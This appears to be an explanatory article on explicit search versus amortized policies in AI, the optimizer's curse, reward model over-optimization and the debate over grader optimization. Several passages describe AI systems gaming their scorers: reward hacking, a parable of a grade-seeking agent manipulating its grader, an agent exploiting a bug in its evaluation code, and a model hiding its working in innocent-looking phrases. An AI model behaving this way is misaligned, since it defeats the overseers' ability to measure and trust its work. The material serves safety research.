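# Explicit search, amortized policies and the exploitation of errors in learned objectives

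## Explicit search, amortized policies and optimization pressure

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can choose an action in two broad ways. In *explicit search*, it generates several options when it has to decide, scores them and takes one with a high score. With an *amortized policy*, it applies a mapping from situations to actions that it learned in training, without comparing options. A chess engine that examines millions of positions before each move works mostly by search, while a network that recognizes faces uses only a learned mapping. Many systems combine the two. The distinction matters in AI safety because scores are rarely quite right, and selecting for high scores tends to favor options whose scores are too high.

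A navigation program plans a drive to work using a map and traffic estimates. Each morning it builds candidate routes, adds up the estimated minutes for each, and displays the shortest. A driver who has made the trip for ten years turns left at the bakery because that has worked before. On an ordinary day the two may pick the same road. If a bridge closes overnight and the map records the closure, the program finds a way around on the first morning, while the driver heads for the bridge. But if the map wrongly lists a muddy farm track as a fast public road, the program will recommend the track on the first day that it seems to save a minute. The driver won't take it because she has never driven that way.

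### The two definitions

Write $x$ for the situation, $A$ for the set of available actions, and $S(a;x)$ for the score of action $a$ in situation $x$. Explicit search, which writers on AI safety often call *direct optimization*, computes

$$a_{\text{search}}(x) = \arg\max_{a \in A} S(a;x).$$

The "arg max" is the action with the highest score, and the system computes it anew for each $x$. In practice, programs can rarely examine all of $A$, so they approximate the arg max by choosing the highest-scoring action they examined.

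An amortized policy needs a function $f_\phi$, usually a neural network, with adjustable parameters $\phi$. It also needs a dataset $D$ of situations paired with good actions $a^*$. Training finds

$$\phi^* = \arg\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,a^*)\sim D}\; L\big(a^*, f_\phi(x)\big),$$

where the loss $L$ measures how far the network's output falls from the good action and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset. From then on the system acts by computing $f_{\phi^*}(x)$. There is an optimization here too, but it runs over parameters instead of actions, and it is finished before the system meets the situation in which it must act.

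The word "amortized" comes from accounting, where it means spreading out a cost. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, traces its use in optimization to variational inference, a family of statistical methods for approximating probability distributions, and notes that researchers in reinforcement learning (training by reward) had been using much the same approach without calling it that. In one of his examples, a network that compresses images of handwritten digits, the learned mapping handled a batch of 1,024 small optimization problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds.

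Amos also describes a second way to train, which needs no examples of good actions. The trainer adjusts $\phi$ so that the network's own outputs score well on average:

$$\phi^* = \arg\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\; S\big(f_\phi(x);x\big).$$

Reinforcement learning is roughly of this kind, so a policy may have been heavily optimized against a score that it never uses when choosing actions.

The two ideals differ most clearly when compute is unlimited. Search then returns the top-scoring action anywhere in $A$, including actions that nobody has ever tried, while a policy with unlimited data and an unlimited network returns whatever best fits its examples. The policy is often less likely to choose odd high-scoring actions, but it may already have learned them if its examples came from a search or if training optimized the score directly.

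### Why strong systems are usually hybrids

Methods can fall between the two definitions. Amos calls a model *fully amortized* if it never accesses the objective after training, and *semi-amortized* if it starts from a learned guess and then improves it by evaluating the objective, typically several times. The simplest example in language modelling is *best-of-N*, which draws $N$ answers from a policy, scores each one and keeps the highest-scoring. With $N=1$ this is the same as sampling from the policy, and with $N=10{,}000$ it is a fairly extensive search, though only among answers the policy could plausibly produce.

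Exhaustive search and a policy used alone both have drawbacks on hard problems. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking three moves ahead for each side means considering nearly two billion lines of play. Acting on the policy alone takes little compute, but leaves no chance to correct a bad first guess. Planning at decision time provides that chance. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) describes such planning as a focused improvement of the policy at the agent's current state. It helps most when the policy or its value estimates are flawed but the agent can accurately predict what its actions lead to.

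AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, is the standard example of how the parts fit together. As Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe it, a single neural network takes in a board position and gives two outputs. One is a probability for each move, which is the policy. The other is a number estimating how the game will end, and a network that produces such estimates is a *value network*. On top of this sits *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS), which grows a tree of possible continuations by running many simulated lines of play from the current position. At each step of a simulation, the program follows the move $a$ that maximizes

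$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

Here $Q$ is the average value found so far for move $a$ in position $s$, $P$ is the policy's probability for that move, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times simulations have tried it, $N(s)$ is the total over all moves, and $c$ is a factor that grows slowly with that total. The search gives more simulations to moves with high average values and to moves that the policy favours but simulations have rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the value network scores it, and the program includes that score in the averages for the moves that led there. After a fixed number of simulations, the program picks its move according to the visit counts $N(s,a)$.

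According to Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the policy limits the breadth of the search tree and the value network limits how deep the search has to go. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, then the leading conventional engine, yet it lost none of the 100 games in their match.

AlphaZero also uses its search to train the network. Training adjusts the policy to match the probabilities the search produced, and the value estimate to match the result of the game, so the next search starts from better proposals. Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber had called this loop *expert iteration* in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017). A slow tree search is the expert, and a fast network is the apprentice that learns from it and guides its next search.

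*Distillation* trains a network to reproduce what a slower process found, and it can carry the results of search into a system that does not run one. In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) trained search programs on board games and recorded what they found in 50 simulations per position. They turned the records into written reasoning that presents the chosen move alongside an alternative and a likely reply, then trained small language models on the text. Qwen3-4B-Base's win rate on games it had not trained on rose from 15% to 45%, and its average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.1 to 36.6. The model runs no tree search when it answers, but it has learned from text that weighs one move against another, so it is not obvious whether to classify it as explicit search or as an amortized policy.

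### The same parts in language models

A language model that answers straight away is an amortized policy that produces the next word given the text so far. Three additions complicate this description.

*Chain of thought* is the text that a model writes as reasoning before its answer. *Test-time compute* is the computation a system uses when it answers, as opposed to during training, and a long chain of thought is one way to use it. Some authors count all test-time compute as search. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) calls a short correct answer from a well-trained model amortized inference and test-time compute "un-amortized inference", while granting that this is an analogy. Under the narrower definition of search above, a model that writes for an hour without comparing two options has not searched. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *When LLM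 Meets Tree Search*, that most chain-of-thought methods follow a single trajectory, which limits both exploration and recovery from early mistakes. Tree search keeps several partial solutions and shifts computation between them.

The third addition is something that scores candidates. A *reward model* is a network that turns an answer into a number, and developers commonly train it to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. A *verifier* checks whether a candidate is correct. It may be exact, like a program that runs tests on code, or another learned model. An *outcome* reward model scores only finished solutions, while a *process* reward model scores the intermediate steps, so a search can drop a bad line early. *Scorer* here means any of these, or a value network. According to Wei and colleagues, tree search works best where verification is reliable, as in mathematics and programming,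 and gains of 10 to 40% over taking the model's single most likely continuation are routinely reported there for methods using MCTS.

All of this machinery is visible from outside the network, but a trained network might also search internally. It would represent possible actions or future words and choose among them by its own standard, with no tree or separate scorer that an engineer could identify. The AI safety literature calls such a network a *mesa-optimizer*. From the outside, it is still an amortized policy, $f_\phi(x)$. Behaviour that looks goal-directed doesn't show that a network searches internally, because a large collection of good learned heuristics can produce similar behaviour.

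### Measuring how hard a process selects

*Optimization pressure* is how strongly a process selects for high scores. The usual yardstick is how far the process moves behaviour away from an unselected baseline, and the usual measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a baseline policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and a selected policy $\pi$ it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

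This is the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer $y$ has become, averaged over the answers that the selected policy gives. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*.

Best-of-$N$ allows an exact calculation in the simplest case, where no two draws are the same and no two scores tie. Rank all possible answers by score on a scale from 0 to 1, so that a single draw is equally likely to land anywhere. The best of $N$ draws lands below a point $u$ only if all $N$ do, which has probability $u^N$, so its density at $u$ is $Nu^{N-1}$. The baseline density is 1 everywhere. The divergence is then

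$$\int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\ln\!\big(Nu^{N-1}\big)\,du \;=\; \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

For $N=16$ this gives $2.773 - 0.938 \approx 1.84$ nats. Since $e^{1.84}$ is a little over 6, the selected answers are typically about six times as likely as under the baseline.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound on the divergence. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. Best-of-$N$ can at most make the good answer certain, which doubles its probability, so the true divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing with $N$. For long answers the error is usually negligible, because each one is improbable. If no answer has probability above $\delta$, the formula overshoots by at most $2N(N-1)\delta$,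 which is less than 0.0005 nats when $N=16$ and $\delta$ is one in a million.

By this measure, pressure grows slowly with effort. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, put best-of-1,000 at about 6 nats and best-of-60,000 at about 10. They also warn against using KL to compare different methods of optimization. Some changes to a policy increase the KL without affecting the score, and a well-aimed change can alter behaviour a lot while adding little KL. In their experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-$N$ for the same improvement. So 1.84 nats is a definite measure of the pressure in best-of-16, but a policy that training has moved by 1.84 nats need not be under the same pressure.

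### Three places where an objective can be wrong

Let $V(a;x)$ be the true worth of an action by the standard the designers intended. The *value error* is $S(a;x)-V(a;x)$. *Over-optimization* means raising the score past the point where true worth stops rising or starts to fall. People often call it *reward hacking* when a system exploits the error. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, on language models trained from human preferences, gives the examples of long, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful, and repeated rare words that trigger a quirk in the reward model.

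Discussions of "the objective" often fail to distinguish three things, each of which can be faulty on its own. Suppose a courier firm trains its drivers by paying a bonus for early deliveries. The bonus is the *training signal*, and it is faulty if it also rewards speeding. The navigation program that a driver consults during the trip is an *external scorer*, and it is faulty if it lists a farm track as a road. The driver's *own learned values* are what he has come to care about, and they can be faulty even if the bonus and the map are perfect. For example, if main roads were always quickest in the town where he trained, he may now prefer them for their own sake, even in a city where they are jammed all day.

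In AI, the same reward model can serve as a training signal or as an external scorer. Wei and colleagues note that a reward in reinforcement learning durably changes the model's parameters, whereas a reward in search guides work on a single problem and leaves the parameters unchanged. An engineer who finds a bug in an external scorer can quickly replace the scorer, but a bug in the training signal has already shaped the policy, and its effects last until someone retrains the policy. Learned values are the hardest to inspect because they aren't stored separately from the rest of the model, and a policy made entirely of habits may have no standard that it maximizes. The scorer and the model's values aren't always separate either, since some methods in the survey use the language model itself to grade the steps it proposes.

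Whether an error in a system's values does harm depends on how strongly the system or its training selects for high scores. Suppose one in a thousand of a policy's answers is terrible but gets the highest score. A single draw returns such an answer 0.1% of the time, best-of-16 about 1.6% of the time, and best-of-1,000 about 63% of the time, though the scorer is equally accurate in all three cases. If capable AI systems act mostly on amortized policies, roughly correct values might be good enough, provided training itself did not select too strongly for the errors. If they search widely over plans, their values must also be accurate for the unusual plans that score highest.

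## The dispute over whether capable AI will search over plans

Early arguments about dangerous AI were mostly about planners. The extreme case is AIXI, an idealized mathematical agent that considers every sequence of actions open to it, predicts the results using every computable theory of its surroundings, and takes the first step of the sequence with the highest predicted reward. AIXI needs infinite computation, so nobody can run it, but it illustrates the worry that an agent examining every plan will find the ones its objective overrates. The systems people train look little like AIXI. Researchers disagree about whether future systems will, and about whether it is sensible to build an agent that searches for highly rated plans.

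### Selection and control

The AI safety researcher Abram Demski distinguishes *selection* from *control*. A selection process can try any number of candidates, evaluate each one, and keep the best. A control process gets only one run. A thermostat, for example, adjusts the heating as the room's temperature changes, but it can't go back and try again if the room gets too hot.

The distinction between selection and control differs from the one between explicit search and amortized policies. Training selects among settings of a network's parameters and usually produces a controller. A controller can itself perform selection if it has a model of the world in which to try out options. The navigation program can't drive five routes and keep the fastest, but it can add up the minutes for each route on its map and choose the shortest total.

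An agent that acts in the world searches mostly over imagined outcomes, which can look too good for two reasons. The agent may predict the outcome wrongly, as when a route planner's map lists a muddy track as a road, or it may predict correctly but evaluate the outcome wrongly, as when the planner counts only minutes and the driver also cares about her suspension. The harder the agent searches, the more likely it is to choose a plan that looks good because of one of these mistakes.

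### Why habit might do most of the work

The simplest reason to expect capable AI to rely mostly on amortized policies is that planning takes more computation, since a planner has to search again in every new situation.

Planning is also much harder outside board games. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about $10^{470}$ possible 100-word emails. Most are gibberish, and no planner could consider more than a tiny fraction of them. Bad plans are also harder to rule out early. A chess program can often abandon a line after a few moves because it has lost its queen, but it is seldom so clear halfway through a business plan that the plan will fail.

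Long plans are also difficult to predict accurately. If a model of the world predicts each step correctly 99% of the time, and one wrong step spoils the plan, a 100-step plan works out as predicted about 37% of the time, and a 500-step plan less than 1% of the time. Engineers who use planning to control machines deal with this by planning again after every step, a method called *model predictive control*. Their planners rely more on feedback than on foresight, so they behave rather like controllers.

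People also seem to combine habit and planning. Cognitive scientists find that people act mainly on habit when a task is familiar or when they are distracted or multitasking, and that they can plan when a problem is new and they have the energy. People also switch between the two as the task demands, whereas AlphaZero uses its policy and value network in the same way in every search.

All this makes a hybrid likely, in which the system searches sparingly because search takes a lot of computation. Search would still matter, because if an AI system plans only 1% of its decisions, they will probably be the unfamiliar, high-stakes ones, where a mistaken objective can do the most damage. Habits also have to be learned from good examples or extensive practice. When nobody has done a task before and the system can't practise it a million times, it has neither, and planning against some learned standard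 may be the only way to make progress.

### Whether imitation is safe

Some people who expect capable AI to use amortized policies also expect it to be safer than AI that plans. They argue that more computation helps a planner find stranger plans but helps a policy fit its examples, so if those examples contain almost nothing dangerous, more computation should make the policy safer. The main remaining danger is *misgeneralization*, in which the network assigns a high probability to a harmful action that the examples don't support.

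A language model asked for a textbook from the year 2100 has no such book in its training data. The data does include present-day guesses about the future, so a model that fits the data better will imitate those guesses more faithfully, but it won't get any closer to the real textbook.

But this limit applies only if the policy learned from a fixed set of examples. A policy that learned from reward, or from the results of a search, may already have learned the odd, high-scoring actions that a planner would find. Predicting what such a policy will do would require examining the attempts it learned from, which may be no easier than examining a planner's plans.

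Saying that an amortized policy "only" models a probability distribution also gives little reassurance, because any behaviour can be described that way, including a ruthless planner's. The risk depends on which distribution the system has learned and how it extends that distribution to new cases. Scaling laws, the regular curves that relate a model's error to its size and training data, help somewhat with cases like those in training. They don't predict which mistakes a model will make on inputs unlike any it has seen, and nobody can list all of those inputs in advance.

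In *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, the alignment researcher Gillen says he once held a strong form of the reassuring view. He believed that language models by themselves were just simulators, that any danger would come from optimizing them with reinforcement learning, and that a little fine-tuning would leave a model close enough to a simulator to be a safe and superhumanly useful helper. He presented this view publicly to people learning about alignment, and has since disowned it. The claim about fine-tuning is especially doubtful, given Gao, Schulman and Hilton's warning that a small KL divergence can accompany a large change in behaviour.

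### Why training might produce a planner

In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, who introduced the term mesa-optimizer, argued that ordinary training could create a planner inside a system even if nobody designed one. Training keeps whatever parameters perform well. On a narrow task, a collection of learned responses may do as well as anything else. As situations become more varied, the network needs more of these responses, until a general procedure for working out what to do takes up less of its capacity than they would.

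A network that must name the best route between any two of 1,000 towns would have to store almost 500,000 routes to memorize the answers. It would need far less room to store the road map, which might have 3,000 roads, and a brief procedure for finding short paths. With the map and the procedure, it can also find another route when a road closes. If training tends to favour compact solutions, it will favour the map and the procedure over memorized routes.

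The procedure's objective may not be the one the trainers wanted. Training only requires the procedure to pick good actions in the situations that come up, and many different objectives would lead to those actions equally well. The courier who came to love main roads for their own sake was a mild case because he acted on habit. If he had planned his routes, he might have searched the whole map for the one with the most main road.

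Those who doubt that capable AI will search over plans usually point to architecture. A language model computes each word in a fixed number of layers, without a loop for growing and pruning a tree of options, so a deep search would be hard to fit into the computation of a single word. That seems right, but nobody knows how little machinery a useful search needs, and large feed-forward networks can compute a very wide range of functions. For instance, language models can learn to carry out linear regression on examples, and they may do it by running an iterative algorithm across their layers. Researchers have also presented a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban as a real example of a learned planner.

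The limit on depth matters less once a model reads its own output. Every word it writes becomes an input for the next, which gives it a loop that the network itself lacks. A model can propose a plan in one paragraph of its reasoning and reject it in the next. It might even encode part of its working in innocent-looking phrases, though it would have to learn to do so in training. Developers can also attach a search program to the model, or the model can write a program that searches and then run it. The last case is awkward for both definitions because the program compares the solutions, not the model, and an inspector who looked only at the network would miss the search.

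Training by reward does not settle whether an AI will search over plans. The researcher beren, in *All of beren's Comments + Replies*, compares it with training a model to predict data. A predictor learns rules of thumb that happen to give a low error, without reasoning about how to reduce that error. He thinks reinforcement learning without a model of the world likewise produces a policy full of heuristics that earn reward. He adds that people could build architectures that optimize for reward directly. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, agreed with several of his points in reply and noted that AIXI does maximize reward in theory. One can therefore doubt that present training methods produce reward maximizers and still accept that other methods could.

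### Agents that aim at a grade

Suppose engineers want an AI system to make diamonds. They might build an *actor*, which proposes plans, and a *grader*, which estimates how many diamonds each plan would yield. They would then train the actor to care only about high grades. Opponents of this design call it *grader optimization*, and they think it fails even when the training works exactly as intended.

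Their complaint applies only to actors that aim for high grades on their plans. A woman who thinks of five things to do with her brother and picks the one that sounds most fun has graded some plans, but she isn't a grader-optimizer, because she wants a good afternoon. The complaint also doesn't cover grading a system during training, which shapes what the system learns but need not make it care about grades. It does cover actors that never tamper with a physical device. The grader could be a hypothetical question, such as how highly Albert Einstein would rate the plan after a long think, and the actor would still have a reason to find plans that Einstein would overrate.

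A parable from the debate compares two ways a mother might bring up a boy who has been fooling around at school. In one, she somehow makes him care about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work and good behaviour. In the other, she makes him care about working hard and behaving well.

At first nobody can tell the two boys apart. Both do their homework, and their mother relaxes. Then the boy who cares about her judgment gets better at predicting it. She has a crush on the gym teacher, and in his model of her judgment, days spent near the gym teacher score slightly too high. He starts hanging around the gym and does a little less work. He is choosing the days that score best, and the error in the scores leads him to the gym even though he didn't set out to cheat.

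As he gets smarter, he begins to study how her judgment works. He discovers that the mother he imagines gives him ten million, instead of her usual eight or nine, if he chalks a certain string of nonsense on a blackboard and tilts his head at a certain angle. This is an excellent plan by his own standard. If he became smarter still, he might look for an argument so persuasive that she would give him any grade he liked, or build another AI to find one.

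The boy who cares about the work becomes just as clever. One morning he notices his friends talking about a video game, foresees that he will daydream through mathematics if he joins in, and goes to discuss a homework problem instead. That took planning, since he predicted the result of one course of action and looked for a better one. But he doesn't want to draw the chalk marks, because drawing them gets no work done. He can still make mistakes. If he read a little popular neuroscience, he might badly overestimate the benefits of letting a friend operate on his brain. But he doesn't want to make such a mistake, and he will try to avoid it if he foresees it.

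The argument's force comes mostly from the number of possible plans. With 10 possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are $10^{20}$ plans, and a grader accurate on ordinary plans may be wildly wrong about some of the others. Choosing the highest of many uncertain estimates tends to pick an overestimate, whatever the chooser's motives. The grade-seeking boy makes this worse by studying the estimates to find their errors. The engineers are also spending computation both on an actor that looks for the grader's weaknesses and on a grader that has to withstand it.

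### Whether planning has a substitute

One reply is that searching over plans is dangerous but may be unavoidable. Generating several plans and choosing the best is useful, so people will build it into AI systems or the systems will learn it. If no safer method is equally capable, advice to avoid planning won't help much, and safety researchers will have to make planning safe. Competition also makes search harder to avoid, because a company that gives it up may lose to one that doesn't, even if both would prefer that everyone used it less.

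Opponents of grader optimization reply that they accept planning, but object to making a high grade the agent's goal and to the idea that a good planner should consider every plan. In their view, a sensible agent chooses which plans are worth considering, and doesn't spend time writing messages that might manipulate it. Most people probably consider about three ways of getting to the shop, and how well they choose depends mainly on the habits that suggested those three.

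This is a fair description of everyday planning, but it doesn't show that such a light search would be enough for very hard problems. People who consider only a few plans still fall for swindles, join cults and invent disastrous ideologies. Some of these cases involve a deliberate manipulator, but in others sincere people seem to have reached a terrible idea by thinking hard about a difficult question. An AI system as capable as a whole society might need to search as much as a society does, and so might encounter dangerous ideas at least as often.

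There is also a mathematical argument that drawing on habit and searching for high scores are less different than they look. Let $\pi_0(p)$ be the probability that an agent's habits suggest plan $p$, and let $U(p)$ be the plan's score. Suppose the agent chooses its plans from a distribution $\pi$ that maximizes the average score minus a penalty for departing from habit:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p\sim\pi}\,U(p) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

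The solution is

$$\pi(p) \propto \pi_0(p)\, e^{U(p)/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The agent samples from its old habits, with extra weight on plans that score well. This resembles what a generative model does when someone asks it for text of a certain kind, and it is also the result of a maximization.

The resemblance is limited because the agent here maximizes over distributions rather than finding the single highest-scoring plan. If a user asks a language model for a 600-word essay in praise of a company, sampling will usually produce something readable. A search for the 600 words that some scorer rates as most positive might return the word "good" 600 times. Habit makes such outputs less likely, but a large enough error in the score can overcome any habit that gives the plan a nonzero probability. If all the other plans have about the same score, a plan with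 a one-in-a-million probability under $\pi_0$ reaches a probability of roughly one half once its score is $14\beta$ higher, since $e^{14}$ is about 1.2 million.

### Whether a better grader would be enough

Another reply is that the boy's mother in the parable is unusually foolish. A good grader would recognize a plan to fool it and give that plan a low grade. It could also see the reasoning that produced a plan. Suppose an AI system proposes making a certain DNA sequence and releasing it in a pond. A grader that sees only this proposal may be unable to tell what the sequence does, but one that reads all the reasoning behind it has a good chance of finding out. Such a grader could also reject any plan that made the actor much more capable without improving the grader to match.

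This would work in principle, but it is worth writing down how much it requires. Let $G(p)$ be the grade of plan $p$, $H$ the set of honest plans, and $F$ the set of plans that fool the grader. Against an actor that finds the highest grade, the engineers need

$$\max_{p\in H} G(p) \;>\; \max_{p\in F} G(p).$$

If a single trick scores above the best honest plan, the actor will choose it, even if the grader gives honest plans high marks and catches nearly every other trick.

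An actor that picks from a few habitual plans can work with a much less reliable grader, because it will seldom think of a plan that fools the grader. Much of the safety that people credit to good motives may come from considering so few plans. An agent that cares about diamonds would also end up exploiting errors in its own predictions if it used a powerful optimizer to find the plan with the highest predicted number of diamonds. A grade-seeker that thinks of only three ordinary plans might never discover the chalk-mark trick.

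### Agents that hold the values themselves

The hardest objection for opponents of grader optimization is that an agent with its own values also has to judge plans. The difference between such an agent and a grader optimizer can be small. In one rough design, a diamond-making agent starts with a plan, samples possible changes to it, predicts how many diamonds would result, and keeps any change that raises the number. To a critic, this still looks like an actor proposing plans to a grader.

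There is still a real difference, which depends on what the agent predicts. Suppose it considers searching its own evaluation code for an arithmetic bug that would make the code return an infinite rating. If it rates plans by the number of diamonds it now expects them to produce, this plan rates poorly, because exploiting the bug produces no diamonds. If it rates plans by the rating it expects to give later, exploiting the bug is the best plan available. Engineers have good reason to build the first kind of agent. But the critics can fairly reply that the second kind has a bad grader, and that a good grader would also evaluate plans by present standards.

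The first kind of agent also has to decide what counts as a diamond. If it runs a huge fleet of factories, an energy saving of 0.001% would be worth a great deal. Suppose it thinks of a process that saves energy but leaves some impurities in the stones. Its training may never have settled whether such stones are still diamonds. The agent isn't trying to fool itself, but as it looks for ways to be more efficient, it keeps reaching cases where its concept of a diamond is vague and a generous reading would let it save energy.

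Defenders of such agents expect them to handle this sensibly. An agent that wants diamonds has a reason to look for savings that raise no doubts, and to set a purity threshold before it relaxes anything, so that a series of small concessions doesn't leave it making something other than diamonds. This is plausible for a reflective agent, but a reflective grade-seeker might take similar care over what counts as a grade, so reflection doesn't clearly favour either design.

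Trainers also have to give the agent its values, and they can instill the wrong ones. If they reward a system for showing diamonds to a camera when it actually held up a photograph, they teach it to value photographs of diamonds. If they reward it for thoughts about pretty, transparent stones, it may later stockpile clear quartz. Similarly, the mother in the parable might raise a son who loves difficulty instead of hard work, and who takes harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse marks. In each case the error happens during training, and an agent that acts faithfully on its values will act on that error too.

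Opponents of grader optimization have a good partial answer, which is that values don't need to be perfect in the way a maximized grade does. A person can love her mother for decades without having a flawless definition of love. Her love influences what she notices and which plans occur to her, and if it lapses in some rare situation, the rest of her life can go on much as before. A missing influence would probably do limited harm, but a wrong one is more worrying, because an agent that mistakenly values photographs will put all its planning ability into getting them.

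The comparison therefore depends on when someone must be able to catch the errors. For a grade-seeker, the grader must remain reliable for as long as the system operates, including after the system becomes more capable. For an agent with its own values, the trainers' judgment must be good enough during training, and the values must then persist through whatever the agent learns later. It is not obvious that the second task is easier to do, although it looks easier to measure in advance.

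### Observations that could separate the views

If capable systems run mostly on habit, extra time to think should help them least on problems unlike their training, because they have few relevant habits to draw on and little ability to plan instead. If they rely on planning, extra time should help most on those problems. Researchers can also look inside a network for signs that it represents several possible actions, predicts their outcomes, and changes its choice when the predictions change.

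Testing for grade-seeking requires a different experiment. Engineers could replace the grader after training and tell the system about the change. A system that aims at grades should quickly adjust to the new grader, whereas one that has learned the old standard should behave much as before. Engineers could also reveal a flaw in the grader and see whether the system exploits it, ignores it or reports it. But a system may exploit flaws out of habit, because training rewarded it for doing so, without any plan to maximize its grade. And a grade-seeker might report the flaw if it expected a second grader to be watching.

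The two sides also disagree about what will happen as search gets stronger. Those who think grader optimization is hopeless expect grades to keep rising while real results eventually get worse, however carefully engineers build the grader. Those who hope better graders will solve the problem expect real results to stay good as long as the grader improves along with the actor.

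## The mathematics of choosing the highest-scoring option

Whether stronger search improves or worsens real results depends on the kind of error in the scores. With some kinds, an agent that picks the top-scoring option always gets less value than the option's score, but its results still improve as it searches harder. With others, harder search brings its results back down to their starting level or below it.

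### Why the top score is usually too high

Suppose an agent has $N$ options. Option $i$ has true worth $V_i$ and score $S_i = V_i + \varepsilon_i$, where $\varepsilon_i$ is the value error. The scores are unbiased, so each option's error averages zero whatever the true worths are. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the option with the highest score is still worth less than its score on average.

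Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let $w$ be the option with the highest score and $b$ the option with the highest true worth. Then

$$S_w - V_w \;\ge\; S_w - V_b \;\ge\; S_b - V_b.$$

The first inequality holds because no option is worth more than $b$, and the second because no option scores higher than $w$. The identity of $b$ doesn't depend on the errors, so the right-hand side averages zero. The winner's overestimate therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero unless the best option always gets the top score. The proof doesn't require the errors to be independent or their distributions to have any particular shape.

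If three options are all worth exactly zero and their errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, the winner's score overestimates its worth by 0.85 on average. The average overestimate is 1.03 with four options, 1.54 with ten and, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, about 2 with 30. Options of equal worth are the worst case, because the errors alone decide which one wins. If the three true worths are one unit apart, the best option wins 73% of the time and the average overestimate falls to 0.54. The original article reported 0.22 for this case, which Smith and Winkler (2007) attributed in a *Correction* to a mistake in their simulation.

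Errors that the options share do less damage. If a route planner's traffic data add five minutes to the estimate for every route, the ranking of the routes doesn't change.

### More search with Gaussian errors

In most searches the options differ in worth. Let each $V_i$ and each $\varepsilon_i$ be an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The scores then have variance 2. If $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws, the highest score is $\sqrt{2}\,m_N$ on average.

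The true worth of the winner follows from a symmetry. $V$ and $\varepsilon$ have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, so each accounts for half of any given score, on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid S=s] = \frac{s}{2}.$$

| Options searched | Winner's average score | Winner's average true worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 |

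The overestimate is as large as the true worth in every row, and both grow as the agent searches more options. Searching 10,000 options instead of 100 adds 0.95 to the true worth of what the agent gets. The gains slow down because $m_N$ grows roughly as $\sqrt{2\ln N}$.

This pattern also holds for larger errors. If the errors are independent and Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, the winner's true value averages $m_N/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$, so larger errors make search less efficient but never harmful. With errors three times as large as the real differences between options, the best of 100 scores 7.93 on average and has a true value of only 0.79, which is still better than a random pick.

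Smith and Winkler propose treating each score as a noisy measurement and combining it with a prior expectation, using Bayes' rule. In the example above, this halves every score, which makes the forecast accurate but leaves the choice unchanged. The choice can change when some scores are noisier than others. A score of 3 with error variance 1 shrinks to 1.5, while a score of 2.5 with error variance 0.25 shrinks only to 2.0, so the option with the lower score is the better choice. As Ben-Haim objects, somebody has to supply the probability distributions. For a powerful planner, that requires knowing how inaccurate the scores are for plans nobody has tried.

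### Errors with heavy tails

Now suppose that a scorer is exactly right about 999 answers in every 1,000. On the remaining one it has a glitch that adds a huge random amount to the score. Let the glitches vary so much in size that the largest one in any sample wins, whatever the answer is worth. Best-of-$N$ then finds the best answer only if the sample contains no glitch, and otherwise it returns an answer of average worth, which is zero. The expected true worth is

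$$0.999^N\, m_N.$$

This comes to 1.52 for $N=10$, 2.27 for $N=100$ and 1.19 for $N=1{,}000$. At $N=10{,}000$ it is less than 0.001, so the search achieves about as much as taking the first answer.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version. The name refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-at}$. Suppose that worth and error are independent, that worth has a finite mean, and that the error is heavy-tailed in a slightly stronger technical sense, with a tail heavier than that of worth by more than a factor of $t$. Then

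$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[V \mid S\ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V].$$

An extremely high score almost always comes from one extreme error, so it carries no information about worth. If instead the error's tail shrinks faster than every exponential, as a Gaussian tail does, and worth is still independent of error and has no upper limit, selecting for higher scores raises expected worth without limit.

The selected answers are no worse than unselected ones, so "catastrophic" is a strong word for this outcome. They are worse only if the answers that trigger glitches also tend to be bad.

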